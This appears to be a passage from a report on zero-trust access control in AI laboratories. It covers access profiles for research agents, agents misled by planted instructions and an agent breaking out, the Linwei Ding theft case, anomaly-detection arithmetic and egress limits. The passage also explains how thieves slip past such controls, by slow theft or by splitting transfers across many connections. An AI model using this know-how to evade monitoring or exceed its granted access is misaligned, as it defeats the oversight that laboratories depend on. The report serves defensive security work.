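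The design also assumes that the attacker hasn't compromised the verifier, the scheduler, the node's operating system or the cluster's administration. This is a strong assumption on a cluster whose nodes share one Slurm key, or after the break-out at OpenAI in July 2026. It holds if an agent merely follows a planted instruction, but not if the agent can take over the machine it runs on. In that case, the laboratory needs isolation that doesn't depend on the verifier.

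### Limits for open-ended research

Li and colleagues concede that the guarantee is only as good as the profile. If the profile omits a resource or sets a loose boundary, the system won't treat an action in that gap as a violation. They recommend that people review the profiles where security matters most.

Some research tasks are easy to describe in advance. An agent running a standard evaluation needs one checkpoint, one set of questions, a known list of software and a folder for the scores, and a template can supply all of them. The six legitimate workflows in the test, each with six to eight actions, resemble this kind of work.

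An access profile is much harder to write for an agent that must find out why a model became worse at arithmetic after fine-tuning. The cause may be in the training data, the software, the settings of an earlier run or a faulty test, and the agent can't know where to look until it starts investigating. A narrow list of permitted files would stop it within minutes, but a list wide enough to cover every possibility would give it most of the researcher's access, much like letting it borrow the researcher's login.

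Nobody can list in advance the files an investigation will need, but an investigation rarely needs to contact an unknown server or send out a terabyte of data. Limits on destinations and outgoing volume can therefore stay tight while the file list stays fairly loose, at least for data of low sensitivity. The tests give this some support, because network limits helped to expose at least two of the four attacks on the working system.

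For more sensitive files, the agent could start with limited access and request more. @IT reports that NIST worries people will approve a stream of requests by reflex, so it points to the idea of a "flight plan", a range of actions that someone approves before the work begins. The agent acts freely within the plan and needs a person's decision only to go beyond it.

The number of requests for additional access depends on how well agents' access plans fit their tasks. If 30,000 agents work around the clock on eight-hour tasks, they complete 90,000 tasks a day, and two requests per task makes 180,000 requests. If one in ten needs a person's approval and each approval takes a minute, reviewing them takes 300 hours a day, or nearly 38 full-time jobs. At one in a hundred, it takes about four people. A laboratory would have to settle most requests by rule, according to the type of task and the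 sensitivity of the data, and reserve human review for those that could lead to disastrous losses, such as requests for access to model weights.

Rules for granting access shouldn't put much weight on the agent's own explanation, because an agent that has picked up a malicious instruction can still give a plausible reason for wanting a file. The researcher's description of the task is better evidence, provided that the system records it before the agent reads anything. If a language model writes the agent's access profile, it should use only that description, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit the profile.

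The agent investigating arithmetic in project A might find a reference to a dataset in project B. The researcher, who has clearance for B, could extend the delegation. The agent would then hold data from both projects, and anything it wrote might mix them, which is the problem of combined data that Booth and colleagues raised. The laboratory could instead start a second agent with read access to B only and have it return a short answer for the researcher to check. This takes some time and computing, and it would fail if the explanation could be found only by comparing the two datasets. In that case the researcher would have to approve an agent with access to both, preferably for an hour and with no internet access.

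## What the checks stop when an account is stolen or an employee is dishonest

People can misuse valid access just as AI agents can. If someone copies a checkpoint through a researcher's account, the storage server logs the researcher's name, whether the researcher or a thief is using the account. The earlier checks are much harder for the thief to get past, because the thief has to pass as the researcher.

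Rose and colleagues expect a well-built zero trust architecture to keep a compromised account away from resources outside its normal work and to stop lateral movement. But they concede that an attacker with valid credentials, or a malicious insider, may still reach anything the account has permission to open. In their example, an attacker with both the login and the company laptop of a human-resources employee may still get into the employee database.

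They also expect attackers to choose victims by what their accounts can reach. On a network where any account can reach everything, a thief can start with the most careless person in the company. If only 20 people can open a checkpoint, the thief has to compromise one of them, and the laboratory can protect those 20 better than everyone else.

### What each attacker has to get past

Suppose a laboratory requires a hardware key and a company laptop that passes a security check at sign-in, and gives each researcher a separate account for each project. Three attackers want a checkpoint that one of the researchers can open.

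| Check | Thief with a copied password | Malware on the researcher's laptop | Dishonest researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware key | Stops the login | Works only after the researcher signs in | No obstacle |
| Laptop check | Stops the login | No obstacle until a scan finds the malware | No obstacle |
| Separate project accounts | Not reached | Confine it to the projects in use | Confine the theft to the researcher's own projects |
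| Approval by a second person | Not reached | Requires a believable request | Requires a believable request |
| Comparison with past behaviour | Not reached | May raise an alarm | May raise an alarm, unless the theft is slow |
| Limit on outgoing data | Not reached | Slows a large theft | Slows a large theft |

The hardware key and the laptop check provide most of the protection against outsiders, but they don't stop a dishonest researcher. They force a serious outsider to take over a researcher's laptop, which is harder than tricking someone into typing a password. An outsider who succeeds has nearly the same access as a dishonest employee, but usually knows less about where the valuable files are and what counts as normal work.

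Narrow permissions help in both cases. If the researcher works on one of 40 projects, the attacker can reach only that project. This greatly reduces what the laboratory can lose, unless that project is the main training run.

### What security exercises have measured

A 2023 exercise by the US agency CISA illustrates what separating parts of a network can and can't do. Its red team attacked a federal agency for months without warning the defenders. CISA (2024) describes two routes in. On the first, the team exploited a known flaw in an unpatched web server and took complete control of the part of the network that ran the Solaris operating system. It couldn't get into the Windows part because it had no credentials that worked there.

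The team then got into the Windows part of the network through phishing and found unsecured administrator credentials, which let it move freely and take over the whole Windows domain, including the most sensitive systems. It also used the agency's trusted connections with partners to break into an outside organisation. According to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*, nobody noticed for five months. CISA criticised the agency's weak segmentation, overly permissive trust relationships and failure to review security alerts every day.

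The team already controlled every surrounding machine but was stopped because it lacked the right credentials, which supports the case for separate access rules. One badly stored administrator login then undid most of that protection. The exercise didn't compare this network with a zero-trust version, so it can't show how far the team would have got, or how soon the defenders would have caught it, under different rules. It also didn't test what a dishonest employee could do.

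Flank Speed, the US Navy's cloud service for email, documents and other office work, was designed for zero trust from the start and has more than 560,000 users. PEO Digital, the Navy office responsible for it, describes two purple-team assessments, in which attackers and defenders work together openly. The first, in summer 2023, tested the service against the 91 activities that the Defense Department requires for its "target" level of zero trust. The second took a month in spring 2024, after two months of preparation, and added 61 "advanced" activities. Flank Speed passed all 91 target activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones.

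An activity in this scheme is something the organisation must be able to do, such as require multi-factor authentication. The published results count these abilities, not attacks. They don't include the attacks the testers tried, detection times or any scenario with a dishonest employee. The second assessment combined penetration testing with demonstrations of the service, and Microsoft, whose software Flank Speed runs on, took part. The Defense Department's zero-trust chief concluded that such defences work very effectively against the latest attacks. That may be true, but a score of 151 out of 152 activities doesn't establish it.

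Flank Speed was also an easier case than most, because the Navy built it from scratch in 2021. The Navy as a whole aims to reach the target level only in the last quarter of fiscal year 2027, according to GovCIO Media's *How the Navy Is Scaling Zero Trust With Flank Speed*. Neither Flank Speed nor its test included anything like a GPU cluster.

A laboratory could run a better test on itself by placing a dummy checkpoint and dummy design documents in its storage and asking a trusted employee to steal them with an ordinary account and laptop. It would not tell the security team. A second tester would start with only a stolen login. The laboratory would record what each tester reached, how much data they got out and how long detection took, then repeat the test with one control switched off. It would need a fair number of trials, because even if the security team caught all ten attempted thefts,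 the true rate of missed thefts could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Surveys of zero-trust adoption are much weaker evidence than either exercise. "Adopted" can mean anything from a new login app to a rebuilt network, and companies can report only the breaches they have found. Vendors' estimates of savings are also unreliable because companies that buy zero-trust products may have larger security teams and newer equipment, which could also reduce their losses. Vendors have an interest in attributing the whole difference to their products.

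### Linwei Ding and Google's documents

The best-documented case of an insider at an AI developer happened at Google, the company that built BeyondCorp. Linwei Ding joined in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sets out what prosecutors say he did:

1. On 21 May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account, and he continued at intervals until 2 May 2023.
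2. He copied text from the source files into Apple's Notes app on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those.
3. He spent from late October 2022 to late March 2023 in China, where he helped to raise money for a start-up that had offered him a senior job. He later founded a company of his own.
4. On 2 December 2023, again in China, he uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google detected this upload. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything.
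5. He resigned on 26 December. About three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. It suspended his access, searched his network history and found the uploads of the previous year.

The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged that a former Google engineer took more than 500 files, and the 2025 version raised the number to more than 1,000. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence that he took more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described chips, networking hardware and the software that coordinates them. Prosecutors didn't accuse him of taking model weights.

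A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Ding received a prison sentence of one year minus a day, with two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

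#### What the access system permitted

Google identified and authenticated every device before it could join the corporate network, and every employee used two-factor authentication. Ding could pass both checks because he used his own account on a laptop that Google had issued. Prosecutors accept that his job authorised him to see confidential material about the data centres.

It is less clear whether Ding needed such broad permissions. According to the indictment, Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports the defence's argument that a wide range of staff and contractors could open many of the documents. The jury convicted him, but its verdict doesn't establish how many people had access. Ding's work included software for GPUs, while the stolen material included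 design specifications for two versions of the TPU, Google's own AI chip. Stricter least-privilege rules might have kept some of those specifications from him, but engineers with a good reason to read them would have had to request access more often.

#### What the monitoring missed

Google logged file transfers from its network and had a data-loss prevention system, which scans outgoing data for confidential material. The logs evidently held enough to reconstruct the uploads, since Google found the uploads once it searched his history. It did so 19 months after the first upload and nearly eight months after the last one in the main series.

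Prosecutors say that copying the material through the Notes app helped Ding evade immediate detection. They don't explain why, but the new PDF files probably lacked the originals' names and labels. The pace may have helped too, since a thousand files spread evenly over the period would be about three a day, which is hard to distinguish from an engineer's ordinary reading.

The three weeks after the December interview were probably the most damaging. Google already knew that he had sent files to a personal account, but according to prosecutors, it found the earlier uploads only after it learned about his company. In the meantime, he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer. A full search of his history on the day of the interview might have found the earlier uploads before he did so. Such a search is too slow to run for every alarm, but a confirmed upload to a personal account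 would justify one.

Google also compared the location of each login with door records. While Ding was in China in December, another employee, an intern according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days at his request. If Ding had logged in from a Chinese address on one of those days, the mismatch should have alerted the security team, but the indictment doesn't mention such an alert. The detection relied on door records that a colleague with no part in the theft had made inaccurate.

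A survey of technology companies in the summer of 2023 would have counted Google as a pioneer of zero trust but missed Ding's uploads, because Google hadn't found them yet.

### Why unusual behaviour is hard to spot

The obvious remedy is a detector that raises an alarm when someone behaves oddly, as a contextual trust algorithm can. Its difficulty is mostly arithmetical. In an illustrative laboratory, 1,000 researchers each open 50 sessions a day, and the detector wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of honest sessions:

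1,000 × 50 × 0.005 = 250 false alarms a day,

or 62,500 in a year of 250 working days. Suppose that one session in the year is a real theft and the detector catches it. The chance that any given alarm is the theft is then about 1 in 62,500. At 15 minutes per alarm, nearly eight analysts would work full time on the false ones, and by the spring they would probably be closing them without much thought.

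A better detector alone won't solve this. For one alarm in 100 to be real, the detector could raise only 99 false alarms in 12.5 million sessions, or about one in every 126,000 sessions.

Even 0.5 per cent is ambitious for research work. A researcher may read two checkpoints a week for months and then compare 40 in an afternoon to find out when a training run went wrong. New staff have no history, and an old history becomes misleading when someone changes project. Before a conference deadline, half a team may work at night and copy data in a hurry. Comparing researchers with their colleagues doesn't help much when each does different work.

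A dishonest employee can also gradually raise the baseline that the detector uses. Suppose it raises an alarm when someone reads three times as much in a week as they averaged over the previous four. A thief who reads 10 per cent more each week stays well below that threshold, but after half a year is reading about 12 times as much as at the start. A fixed ceiling based on the project's needs would catch this, but someone has to decide what those needs are.

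Several changes to the set-up have a much larger effect than a slightly better detector.

| Change in the illustrative laboratory | False alarms a year |
|---|---|
| None | 62,500 |
| Require a second sign, which wrongly appears in 1% of flagged honest sessions | 625 |
| Watch only frontier checkpoints, which 20 people open five times a day each | 125 |
| Watch only those checkpoints and require the second sign | About 1 |
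| Judge each person's total once a month instead of each session | 60 |

The result in the third row depends on narrow permissions. If all 1,000 researchers could open the frontier checkpoints, the analysts would have to watch all 1,000 people. With access limited to 20 people, there are 125 alarms a year, or one every other working day, so an analyst has time to call the researcher's project lead.

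The second sign might be an unusually large transfer out of the cluster, or access to a file that the researcher's current project doesn't use. It has to be fairly independent of the first. If deadline week makes people both work at night and move large files, the two signs will appear together in honest sessions and the number of alarms will fall much less. The laboratory also misses more thefts when it waits for both signs. If each appears in 80 per cent of thefts and the two are independent, both appear in only 64 per cent.

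Monthly totals are suited to detecting slow theft because they add up small amounts that look harmless one day at a time. They would not stop someone who takes one checkpoint in an afternoon, since the alarm could come weeks later. The figure of 60 also assumes that the detector is as accurate on monthly totals as it is on single sessions.

These checks require a detailed record of what employees do. Rose and colleagues warn that the traffic an organisation inspects may contain private information, so the organisation may need to inform its users or get their consent. They also warn that stored monitoring data becomes a target, because an intruder can use it to work out where to go next.

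### Limits on outgoing data

A cap on the speed at which data can leave the protected environment (egress) doesn't require the system to judge anyone's intentions. It applies equally to a thief, an employee, an administrator and an AI agent. At 10 megabytes a second, one terabyte takes

1,000,000 ÷ 10 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 10 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
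| A checkpoint with its training state | 3 terabytes | 83 hours |
| A model's weights | 1 terabyte | 28 hours |
| The same weights, stored at a quarter of the precision | 250 gigabytes | 7 hours |
| 1,000 documents of 1 megabyte each | 1 gigabyte | 100 seconds |
| A description of a new training method | 1 megabyte | 0.1 seconds |

The cap relies on weights being very large. It would barely have slowed Ding, who could have sent out his thousand files in a couple of minutes if they were about a megabyte each.

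A speed limit also only delays a theft, so someone has to notice the transfer and stop it before it finishes. At 10 megabytes a second, a one-terabyte transfer that starts at six on a Friday evening finishes just before ten on Saturday night. A thief can also send one megabyte a second, hoping it goes unnoticed among ordinary traffic, and finish in less than 12 days. The laboratory therefore needs to track the total amount of data sent as well as limit the speed. The limit must also cover the whole environment. If it applied to each connection separately, a thief with 20 connections could take the terabyte in less than an hour and a half.

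A laboratory that moves a finished model to another data centre can't always wait 83 hours, so it has to lift the limit for that route or keep a separate, closely guarded route. Whoever can approve that exception can also let a theft through. A physical limit like the one in the SL5 draft is harder to lift than a software setting, but neither applies to a disk that someone carries out of the building.

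Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025 along with other protections for its more capable models. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the controls restrict the rate of outgoing traffic and security systems can block a transfer when unusual bandwidth suggests that weights are leaving. The company expected the limits to become low enough, over time, to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. It didn't claim to have reached that goal. As a side benefit, the company had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems.

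The accompanying report from Anthropic lists the egress limits alongside two-party authorisation and control over the software on employees' computers. These measures protect model weights against non-state attackers. Anthropic reserved the right to change them, or to turn them off for a model found not to need them, so the limits that apply today may differ from the 2025 description.

### How many people the laboratory still has to trust

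Narrow access reduces the number of people who could misuse any one asset. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of deciding to steal a checkpoint. If all 1,000 researchers can open it, the chance that at least one of them decides to steal it is about 10 per cent a year. Limiting access to 20 researchers and ten administrators lowers that chance to 0.3 per cent.

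The real improvement is probably smaller, because dishonesty isn't spread at random. A foreign intelligence service that wants the checkpoint will try to bribe or threaten one of the 30, much as Rose and colleagues expect thieves to go after the most useful accounts. Time-limited grants shrink the group further on any given day, but they don't stop a person whose grant is current.

Requiring a second person's approval means the lab doesn't have to trust any one of the 20 completely. A researcher who wants to copy the weights then needs an accomplice or, far more likely, a colleague who approves the request without reading it. Ding's colleague scanned a badge for him on three separate days, and a friend's request to approve a routine-looking transfer may seem no stranger than that.

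The ten administrators are harder to constrain, because some of them can edit the policy engine's rules and others can switch off alarms. The laboratory can divide these powers, so that the person who edits the rules can't approve the edit or delete the record of it. A theft would then require two or three administrators to cooperate, but the laboratory still has to trust them not to.
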